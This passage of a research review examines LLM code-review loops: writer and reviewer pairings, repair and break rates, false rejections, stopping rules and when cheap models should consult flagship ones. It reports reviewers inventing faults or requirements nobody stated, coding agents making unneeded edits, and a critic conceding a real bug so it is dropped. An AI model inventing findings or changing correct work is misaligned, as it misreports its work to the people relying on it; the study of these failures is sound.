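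The experiment tested one pair of models on single-file puzzles. Both mixed pairings differed significantly from the writer working alone, but the difference between the two pairings (89.7% against 82.8%) was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14). At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program, and Xiang and colleagues don't say how many others were like it. A reviewer that could run tests would probably have done better.

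Both models were flagships and cost about the same per task, so the experiment compares a stronger reviewer with a weaker one and is not evidence about distillation.

### The arithmetic of a review

Let p be the share of drafts that are right, r the repair rate and b the break rate. Then:

```
accuracy after review = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r
```

The first term is the right drafts that survive the review, and the second is the wrong drafts that it repairs. Review raises accuracy only if it repairs more drafts than it breaks, which means (1 − p)r must be greater than pb. Rearranged, the condition is:

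```
p < r / (r + b)
```

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy the same way for models that correct themselves, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the two rates to repeated rounds of self-correction.

The condition implies that review by a careful model can lower accuracy while review by a careless one raises it. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked open models to reconsider their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the 8B model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5% for the 70B model. The 8B model still gained 25.5 points on school mathematics, where it had started at 17%. The 70B model lost 1.1 points on reading questions because it had started at 89% and so had far more right answers to lose.

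Xiang and colleagues publish counts but not rates or thresholds. Dividing their counts gives these figures:

| Writer and reviewer | Drafts right (p) | Repair rate (r) | Break rate (b) | Review helps if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 0.72 | 26/33 = 0.79 | 5/83 = 0.06 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 0.72 | 21/33 = 0.64 | 6/83 = 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Claude, reviewed by itself | 0.91 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/106 = 0.03 | 0.91 |
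| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 13/106 = 0.12 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude would have helped only if fewer than 71% of Claude's drafts had been right, but 91% of them were. The 71% threshold is rough because it depends on only ten failed drafts. One more repair would have raised it to 77%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 62%.

The rates depend on the writer as well as the reviewer. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's failures but only 30% of its own, presumably because the mistakes a strong writer still makes are hard to find. If so, review helps less when the writer is better, as when a cheap model reviews a flagship, because fewer drafts are wrong and the wrong ones are harder to repair.

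### Reviewers that reject correct code

Some reviewers only give a verdict and leave the changes to the writer. For these reviewers, the equivalent of breaking working code is wrongly rejecting it, which may lead the writer to change it.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. Each program had a correct version and a buggy one. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both an explanation and a fix. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs under the first prompt and 73% under the third, while its acceptance of buggy programs fell from 2.4% to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejections rose much less, from 26% to 34%.

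Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the models claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, they faulted the program for breaking a requirement nobody had stated.

The true rates are much lower for current models, including cheap ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs when given the longest prompt, compared with an average of 60.7% for the original five models.

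Much of the remaining 20.3% came from faults in the benchmarks. In MBPP, the largest of the three, the test code defined its checks but never ran them. MBPP's 533 pairs of programs also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Farrag first removed programs that failed better tests, then found defects in another 79 programs that had passed them. The corrected labels showed that many of the apparent false rejections had been right. With those labels, the cheap models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix.

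Asking for a fix still made reviewers a little too strict, but when they correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. For 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, Farrag estimates that the longer prompt adds about two false rejections and produces about nine working fixes.

Farrag's figures imply a repair rate of about 92%. Even if every false rejection led to a broken program, review would increase the share of correct programs for any writer that gets fewer than 94% of its drafts right. But the bugs were planted in short functions, and they were probably much easier to find than the mistakes GPT-5.5 and Claude made on hard problems. Harder material may also lead to more false rejections. Farrag cites Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench (2026), in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

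### How a request for faults produces them

Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the yes or no first and the explanation afterward. A model that answers straight away gives its verdict before it explains, so a mistake in the written explanation can't have caused the rejection. The request for an explanation and a fix must itself have made the model more likely to say no. GPT-4o's results fit this account. Its explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it had rejected the program and then described it as correct.

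A likely reason is that a request for a fix implies that something is broken. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as coding agents on 200 reports of real bugs that had already been fixed, so no change was needed. The models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 60.5% of the time when it saw only the bug report, but 36.5% when the prompt also told it to edit the code. Raising its reasoning effort made no significant difference.

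The agents often recognized that the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 80% of runs under each of two prompts. It left the code alone in 65.5% of runs when told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, and in 80.5% when told to report back without making changes if it couldn't reproduce the bug. The prompts differed in whether they gave the model permission to do nothing. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible for the unnecessary changes, because most of the coding tasks used in reinforcement learning require a change.

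Unneeded editing is also common when there is a real bug to fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 2,717 of the 15,191 code changes agents made in successful fixes, or about 18%, were unneeded.

The wording of a request can also lead models to make their answers worse outside programming. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of an instruction to reconsider their answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. When the instruction encouraged switching more strongly, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

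### Deciding first whether to intervene

Xiang and colleagues propose that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene, and keep the writer's structure when in doubt, but they didn't test this. Asking for a separate decision is not enough alone. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for one, and GPT-4o still rejected most of the correct HumanEval programs when it also had to supply a fix.

Gloaguen and colleagues' prompt that permits doing nothing is a closer test. They also tried it on bugs that a weak model had attempted to fix and failed, where leaving the code alone was the wrong response. These are the shares of runs in which the agent made no change, first with the plain bug report and then with the new prompt:

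| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug already fixed (no change is right) | 65.0% → 80.5% | 60.5% → 88.5% |
| Failed attempt at a fix (no change is wrong) | 70.7% → 81.3% | 77.3% → 93.6% |

The prompt made both models less likely to edit code, whether or not it needed editing. This lowered both the break rate and the repair rate, so whether the prompt helps depends on how many drafts are correct to begin with. It did harm when a draft contained a plausible but wrong fix, which is what a reviewer most needs to catch, but not when nobody had tried to fix the bug.

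Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict from a model's first answer whether a revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B got 80.8% of the reading questions right at first, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when a gate decided whether to revise. But on questions about cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised and stayed at 56.1% with a gate. Zhang could not confirm that every gate had been tested on fresh data, so the gates' successes may be overstated.

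Jin and Chen instead checked the reviewer's decision by running code. Their filter tests the original program and the reviewer's fix, and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or makes things worse. It cut false rejections on HumanEval from an average of 54.8% to 16.3%. The filter relied on the benchmark's own tests, which are better than those a reviewer usually has. In Farrag's replication, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections with access to hidden tests.

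### Review against planning

An expensive model can also help by writing a plan before the cheap one starts. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) compared planning with review, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that specializes in code and a 32-billion-parameter general Qwen model. The smaller model wrote all the code. The larger one either wrote a plan for it to follow or reviewed its finished program and sent back a list of bugs.

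| Arrangement | HumanEval+ problems solved |
|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 78.0% |
| Larger model alone | 84.1% |
| Larger model plans, smaller model writes | 75.6% |
| Smaller model writes, larger model reviews | 87.8% |

Letting the smaller model run the example tests and try again raised the last figure to 90.2%, but that improvement came from test results as well as review.

Miller examined 15 problems that the smaller model had solved alone but failed when given a plan. In seven, the smaller model used a library function suggested in the plan without importing it. In five, the approach was sound but the smaller model introduced a bug while implementing it. Miller's explanation is that a plan gives general advice before the code exists, while a review points to specific faults in written code.

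The loss from planning was only four problems out of 164, so it could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between planning and review is harder to attribute to chance. It is less clear whether the pair is better than the larger model alone, because Miller switched off that model's reasoning mode when it worked alone and switched it on when it planned or reviewed. The problems were also single functions, which need little planning. A planner might help much more on a job with many files.

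Review helped less when the task description was less detailed. It added 9.8 points on HumanEval+, whose tasks come with detailed descriptions and examples, but only 2.3 points on MBPP+, where a task is typically one sentence and one example. The smaller model got only 67.5% of the MBPP+ tasks right, so the reviewer had more mistakes to find than on HumanEval+. It must have repaired a smaller share of them, broken more working programs, or both. Having the larger model write a fuller description first didn't help on MBPP+. Skipping review for tasks with little detail was slightly worse than always reviewing.

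### Cheap and expensive reviewers from one family

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare a cheap and an expensive reviewer from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and Song had five errors planted in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude then looked for the errors. In the reviews below, these reviewers saw the finished piece but not the original request.

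| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The cheap Gemini model missed more errors than the larger one, but a slightly higher share of its findings matched a planted error. Its weakness in this test was missing errors rather than inventing them. Song didn't test whether the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

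The reviewers' severity labels were a poor guide to which findings were real. Reviewers other than Claude gave a rating of major or critical to 70.0% of the findings that matched a planted fault, but also to 54.7% of those that didn't. A workflow that requires the writer to address every major or critical finding before moving on would make the writer deal with more than half of the apparent false alarms. Some of those may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

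Song's data have serious weaknesses. Software matched findings to errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Many of Claude's reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, which may have lowered Claude's score. Song also excluded one set of Claude's reviews because their origin was uncertain, and has no raw output for the rest.

### Whether a second model makes different errors

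A reviewer can catch a mistake only if it doesn't share it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models, some as both solvers and checkers, on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a checker as:

```
verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy
```

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This measure assumes that the solver can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. A false rejection therefore only leads to another attempt, whereas in Xiang and colleagues' experiment it could destroy a working program.

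Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers more closely resembled their own. Part of the advantage across families may arise because a strong checker is often paired with weaker solvers from other families, and weaker solvers leave more errors to catch.

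Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A model that has already checked its work has little to gain from checking it again. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts and Claude didn't because Claude had already spent more than twice as long on each draft than GPT-5.5 had.

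These results suggest that if distillation makes a cheap model's solutions resemble those of the flagship it was distilled from, the flagship may accept too many of the cheap model's mistakes when reviewing its work. Lu and colleagues' comparisons within model families provide some support for this, but they didn't isolate the effect of distillation.

Models from different developers still find many of the same errors. In Song's experiment, two separate reviews by Claude had 52% of their detected errors in common, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7% and two by GPT-5.4 found 52%. The two GPT-5.4 reviews were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so much of the mixed pair's improvement over two Claude reviews may have come from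 GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

On multiple-choice questions the overlap is larger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, according to Song, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The figure was 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions in that test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the overlap somewhat because they have only a few wrong options, while a program can fail in many more ways.

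Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, even if some are told to disagree. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously agreed that a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL was real. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

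## Experiments on repeated review

In a second round of review, a pair of models can fix a bad draft or make a good one worse. Repeated review also requires deciding when to stop.

Suppose that in every round a pair repairs half of the wrong drafts and breaks a tenth of the right ones. By the arithmetic of a single pass, a round helps only while fewer than 83% of the drafts are right. Over several rounds, the share of right drafts moves toward that figure from above or below:

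| Right at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% | 85% | 84% |

Once the share of correct drafts levels off at 83%, each round still breaks about eight drafts in every hundred and repairs about eight others. If the loop can detect a correct draft and stop there, it never breaks one. Three rounds would then take the first group from 60% to 95% correct, compared with 82% for the same writer and reviewer without that stopping rule.

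Real correction rates don't stay constant, because drafts that are still wrong after two rounds tend to be harder. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds of self-correction on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first round produced most of the improvement. When each revision automatically replaced the previous answer, the larger model performed best in the second round and slightly worse in the third.

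### Finding a correct program and losing it

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often a model loses a correct program. Qwen2.5-7B started from faulty versions of 30 short Python functions and revised each one three times. It had to go through all three revisions even if the program was already correct. Before each revision it received one of six kinds of test report, with 150 runs for each kind. These are the shares of programs that were correct after each revision for four of them:

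| Report | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trace (the result, with details of failures) | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current result only (pass or fail) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Trace from the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| No report | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

With current traces, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, while the share that still had one fell to 69.3%. Thus 16.0% of runs had found a correct program and lost it. In probability theory, a process that enters an absorbing state never leaves it. Gao and colleagues call correctness non-absorbing because the next revision can undo it.

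Average correctness didn't fall when the writer saw only the current result or no report. Of all the runs with only the current result, about 80% found a correct program, but 8.0% found one and then lost it. The detailed reports helped the writer find more correct programs, but the writer kept fewer of them.

The reports in this experiment are hard to compare fairly because each one also affects which runs reach a correct program. Gao and colleagues therefore took one correct and one faulty version of each of 27 functions and asked for a single revision of each version, this time allowing the model to return the code unchanged. Each condition had 135 runs. When the 7-billion-parameter model started from correct code, it broke no programs if it saw only the current result or no report. With a current trace, it was counted as breaking 5 programs, all for the same function. In those runs it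 answered that it was done but supplied no code, and the software counted this as a failed revision. If the same thing happened in the first experiment, some of the fall from 82.0% came from how the software counted these answers, not from bad edits.

Outdated traces did more harm. When given a trace from the faulty version, the model broke 12 of the 135 correct programs, and a 14-billion-parameter model broke 34, compared with 4 when given a current trace. One function encrypts a message by shifting each letter four places, where the faulty version had shifted it twelve. Given the old trace, the smaller model changed the four back to twelve in all five runs. A reviewer could cause the same problem by commenting on a draft that the writer has since changed.

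These results come from small models and short functions, and a normal loop wouldn't force a writer to revise code that already passes. Gao and colleagues also tried limits of one to eight revisions on 24 real bugs from larger projects and found no clear effect. But only 25 of 576 runs ended with an accepted, correct fix, so this is weak evidence about longer loops.

### Reviewing the same work twice

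The reviewer's behavior can change in later rounds too. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Some reviews ended after one round. In others, the reviewer asked questions, a separate session of Claude answered them as the author, and a third session reviewed the same, unrevised work with the questions and answers in view.

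In the first round, the reviewer found an average of 2.64 planted errors per piece and raised 5.23 false alarms. In the second round, it found only 0.37 more planted errors per piece and raised 3.24 more false alarms. It found no further planted errors in half of the pieces. A second review by a session that saw no questions or answers added even more false alarms.

Song's explanation is that a reviewer under pressure to report something new will make up findings once it has reported the obvious errors. As in Song's earlier experiment, some of the apparent false alarms may have been real faults. In a real loop of review and revision, the writer would fix many real errors after the first round, so false alarms might make up an even larger share of later findings, unless the fixes introduced new faults.

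Song also noticed that the reviewer sometimes criticized the author's answers instead of reviewing the work. In one early trial, three of its four new findings were about the answers. Telling it to ignore the answers helped only a little. A writer that argues its case at length may therefore give the reviewer more to object to.

A reviewer also has to remember which findings the writer has dealt with. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,269 real code reviews that people had carried out over two to ten rounds. At each round, a model read the discussion so far, listed the faults, and said whether each was new, open, resolved or reopened. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, correctly identified a fault, it got the status right 79.7% of the time. The figure was 71.2% for GPT-5.2 and 44.3% for Qwen3 Max. The models forgot faults that were still open and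 reported resolved ones as new.

Overall, Haiku found faults about as well as GPT-5.2, but it got worse in later rounds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of findings that are real with the share of real faults found, fell from 0.65 in round two to 0.52 in round nine. GPT-5.2 scored about 0.60 in both rounds. Few reviews lasted that long, so the late scores are noisy.

### Adding a critic

If a reviewer raises too many false alarms, another model could check its findings before the writer acts on them. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, built a loop with three roles, all filled by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

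1. The main agent writes a program or a plan.
2. A reviewer lists its faults, and a critic looks for false alarms and missed faults in that list. They exchange comments until they agree, for at most five rounds. Nobody edits the work during this inner loop.
3. The main agent revises the work, and the reviewer and critic start again on the new version. This outer loop ends when the reviewer finds no faults on its first attempt and the critic immediately agrees.

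On 105 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved 87%. Claude alone and Claude with one reviewer each solved 77%, and Claude with two independent reviewers solved 75%. MARS, an existing method that uses three independent reviewers and a fourth model call to combine their reports, solved 82%. Adversarial Review's lead over MARS is about five problems, which could be chance. Its lead over the single-reviewer method is larger, but that method allowed only one revision, so Adversarial Review's extra revisions may explain some of the gain.

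The critic lowered scores on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real code changes. The models only reviewed these changes, and another model scored how well their comments matched those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review had an F1 score of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods tested, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer.

Qiu and Gill describe two cases of what they call false consensus, which they attribute to a protocol that pushes the models to agree. In the first, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the second, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug.

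In the revised version, the critic had to agree with a finding, disagree and cite code that contradicted it, or raise a doubt without such evidence. If the critic raised a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the finding, or cite code that refuted it and drop the finding. This increased the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533, a gain of 0.076 (about 17%). The revised version beat a single reviewer by half as much, 0.038.

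Requiring evidence may not explain the whole gain. The new prompt also included an instruction for the reviewer to keep all of its findings when the critic agreed, which could have raised the score by itself. Qiu and Gill also designed the prompt after studying failures on the same benchmark they tested it on, so it might help less on other code.

The original version, without the evidence requirement, fixed 75.2% of 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% for Claude alone and 72.6% for MARS, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens as Claude alone. In one task, the critic redirected the main agent from a symptom to its cause, which led to a shorter fix that worked. In another, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a certain function separately, and the critic didn't reject it as outside the task. The main agent wrote extra code to handle that case, and the result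 failed the tests. Claude alone had solved the same task with a smaller change.

### When to stop

The payment code from the introduction can show how different stopping rules go wrong. Suppose the first draft can charge a customer twice, the second is correct, and later drafts only add unnecessary safeguards.

| Stopping rule | How it can stop too early | How it can stop too late or never |
|---|---|---|
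| Fixed number of rounds | With no revisions allowed, the double charge stays | With six revisions, the writer keeps changing correct code |
| Reviewer approval | The writer insists that the payment service blocks duplicates, and the reviewer wrongly gives way | The reviewer finds a gap in every new safeguard |
| Drafts stop changing | The writer disputes the finding and leaves the code alone | The writer rewords the error message every time |
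| No new blocking findings | The reviewer rates the double charge as minor | Each safeguard leads to another finding rated as blocking |
| Passing tests | No test covers a repeated charge | A faulty test rejects correct code |
| Best earlier version | The reviewer picks the first draft because it is simplest | Picking a version doesn't end the loop, so it also needs a limit |

A fixed number of rounds can be the best rule or the worst. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, tested several rules on school mathematics with small open models. Under favorable conditions, five compulsory rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, more than any other rule they report for that setting. They then gave the model a mismatched repair prompt, which made it likely to break right answers. These are the results on 500 problems:

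| Rule | Final accuracy | Average repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most of eight checks approve | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of the checks approve | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always run five rounds | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when another round would probably do harm | 72.2% | 0.72 |

The stricter approval rule did worse than the looser one. It probably sent more correct answers back for repair, where the model often made them wrong. Any loop that requires a reviewer to be nearly certain before accepting a draft runs this risk.

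The rule in the last row uses the checks to estimate the chance that the current answer is right, then compares it with the threshold at which repairs and breaks balance. That threshold was about 95% in the favorable setting and 29% in the stress test, so an estimate between the two would lead the rule to continue in the first and stop in the second. The rule needs up to 300 labeled examples to estimate the repair and break rates, and its small lead over no repair could be due to chance.

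Approval can come almost at once or not at all. Gao and colleagues replayed several stopping rules on their 900 runs:

| Stop when | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that were wrong | All runs accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer says it is finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| A 14-billion-parameter reviewer approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The writer says it is finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |

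The writer usually marked its work as finished after the first revision. The larger reviewer was a much better judge, nearly as good as running the tests. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a reviewer from a different developer, approved 99.1% of all revisions, of which 29.8% were wrong, so its different origin didn't make it a useful check. The tests that determined correctness came from the same benchmark as the visible ones. Tests that a programmer writes for a real project would probably miss more errors.

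At the other extreme, *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes a critic that never approved a draft before the six-round limit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model acted as writer, critic and judge on 60 questions that required facts from several passages. Qiu and Gill's rule could also run indefinitely, because any disagreement between reviewer and critic leads to another revision, even if the objection is mistaken. On SWE-bench Verified, they limited the outer loop to two passes for the plan and two for the code.

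Shrivastava also tested stopping when two successive revisions had barely changed the meaning of the draft. With this rule, the loop ended after an average of 3.9 rounds and used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. But the first draft scored slightly higher than the sixth, so the rule mainly saved money by shortening a loop that wasn't helping. In one example, the answer to a yes-or-no question grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds. These questions need only short answers, and revision might help more with longer work.

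*AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, ends its revision loop only when the new draft closely resembles the old one and the reviewer's score has improved by less than a point. It requires both conditions because either can be misleading alone. A draft can stop changing because the writer is ignoring the reviewer, and the system's developers had seen the writer make superficial edits while the reviewer repeated much the same comments. They had also seen scores stay level by chance. However, both conditions would also be met if the writer and reviewer were stuck repeating themselves.

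None of these experiments tests a rule that ends the review after a round with no new blocking findings. Song's results suggest that such a round may never come, since the reviewer kept reporting new findings. The reviewer's memory also matters, because reporting a resolved fault as new would restart the loop, and forgetting an open fault would let the loop end. Severity labels offer limited protection, because the reviewers in Song's earlier experiment often rated apparent false alarms as major or critical.

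Keeping the best earlier version protects against later damage if something can identify which version is best. Wu and colleagues replaced the saved answer only when a new one received at least five more approvals than it, out of a possible eight. In seven settings, this rule was never more than two percentage points worse than no repair. With a Llama model whose approvals were almost uninformative, keeping the answer with the most approvals was 45 points worse than requiring the five-vote margin.

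Gao and colleagues tested a similar safeguard, which accepted a revision only if it passed a separate set of tests. It kept all 135 correct programs intact, while an ordinary loop broke 13. But it repaired only 93 faulty programs, while the ordinary loop repaired 100. The safeguard blocked some revisions that might have led to a correct program later.

Estimates of how much a loop could gain from picking the best version are often too high. Shrivastava found that choosing each question's highest-scoring draft would raise the quality score from 0.670 to 0.785, but the same noisy scores were used to choose and grade the drafts, so this method would show a gain even if all the drafts were equally good. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), for example, a model locating objects in pictures appeared to reach 82.0% accuracy when researchers used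 the answer key to pick its best attempt. Its last attempt was right 64.0% of the time, while a single attempt with no revision was right 79.6% of the time.

Picking the best of several versions can work when there is a reliable way to compare them. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. The share of cases they found swung between 100% and zero from one version to the next. A second agent that tried to guide the rewriting made the swings worse, but one that picked the best version at the end prevented the collapse. It could compare the versions on records with known answers, a check that a code reviewer usually doesn't have.

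### Pairs of unequal strength

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about pairing a cheap model with an expensive one. Song, Shrivastava, and Qiu and Gill each used a single model in every role. Zheng and colleagues tested models separately on reviews written by people. Gao and colleagues had a larger model judge a smaller one's programs but never gave the smaller model the criticism. Wu and colleagues used small open models and didn't study the effect of a difference in strength.

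Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did have stronger models criticize weaker ones over several rounds. The supervisor commented on each step of the writer's reasoning, and the writer tried again, with a limit of one to four rounds. These are some of the results on difficult science questions and on AIME, a mathematics competition:

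| Supervisor and writer | Test | Limit of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | Science | 67.7% | 63.1% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B | Science | 68.2% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | AIME | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.1 and Nemotron 3 Super | AIME | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Chen tested four pairs on three benchmarks, and in nine of the 12 combinations accuracy fell at least once as the limit on review rounds rose. Many of the falls were small, Chen ran each test only once, and AIME has only 30 problems. Still, a limit of one round never gave the best result, which would be unlikely if further rounds made no difference. Extra rounds seem to have helped these pairs, but no single limit was consistently best.

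It is less clear whether the pairs did better than the writers alone. GPT-5.4 Nano showed the largest apparent gain, rising from 26.7% to 90.0% on AIME when the same model at higher effort supervised it. But a majority vote over five of Nano's answers scored 88.9%, which is hard to explain if a single answer was right only 26.7% of the time. On programming problems, Nemotron fell from 78.9% alone to at most 15.4% with supervision, a drop so large that something other than bad criticism may have caused it. Chen reports a strong correlation (0.90) between how far the supervisor outscored the writer and how much the writer gained, but this depends heavily on two AIME pairs in which the writer reportedly scored only 11.7% alone.

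## Trials in which a cheap model can consult an expensive one

Letting a cheap model choose when to consult an expensive one can cost much less than having the expensive model review every draft, but mistakes the cheap model doesn't detect won't trigger a consultation.

Suppose a cheap model attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 800 right. It sends some of the 1,000 to a flagship, which gets 90% of those right. The table compares three cheap models that are equally accurate but send different tasks. The first two each send 10% of the tasks they got right. The third picks tasks at random, so it sends 20% of the tasks it got right and 20% of those it got wrong.

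| | Sends 70% of failures | Sends 20% of failures | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures sent | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| Successes sent needlessly | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Failures the flagship corrects | 126 | 36 | 36 |
| Successes the flagship gets wrong | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Failures never sent | 60 | 160 | 160 |
| Right in the end | 918 | 828 | 820 |

A model that asks at random sends the flagship 200 tasks, almost as many as the 220 sent by the best of the three models, but gains 20 right answers instead of 118. If a flagship task costs ten times as much as a cheap one, the best pair costs about a third as much as giving the flagship every task and gets slightly more right (918 against 900).

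The example favors the flagship, because models share errors and a real flagship would probably do worse on the cheap model's failures than on its successes. If it corrected only half of the failures and got all the successes right, the best pair would get 870 right.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help (2026)* treats the decision as a comparison of expected values, which the cheap model updates as it works. Without the updating, the rule is roughly:

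```
ask if  p < q − c / V
```

Here p is the cheap model's chance of success, q is the flagship's, c is the cost of asking and V is the value of a correct result. If q is 90%, asking costs $0.50 and a correct result is worth $5, the cheap model should ask whenever p is below 80%. If its true chance is 60% but it estimates 95%, it won't ask, and each such decision loses $1 on average. The paper proves a bound that links the method's success to calibration, and in its simulations poor calibration causes the expected failure. It doesn't establish whether the signals from current models are calibrated well enough.

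*Act or Escalate? (2026)* tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Each model could act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. Overconfident models acted when they should have passed the decision on, and underconfident ones passed on decisions they could have handled. Even models in the same family behaved differently, so a threshold for passing on decisions that suits one model may not suit a cheaper one from the same family.

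### How often cheap models ask

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) reports the most detailed trial. Gemini 3 Flash did the work at low effort, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave advice at high effort. The tasks were fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service for a telecom company (τ²-bench).

When the workflow's coordinating model decided whether to consult Pro, it made only about one request every two tasks. Between 64% and 77% of these requests came in the last third of a run, when much of the work was already done.

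The researchers then gave the decision to a separate controller called ARIA, which ignores the cheap model's confidence. It looks only at how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains a recognized error, and whether Pro has already given advice. These make 24 possible situations, and the controller learns from training tasks in which of them a consultation pays. It scores each run as:

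```
G = Y − κN
```

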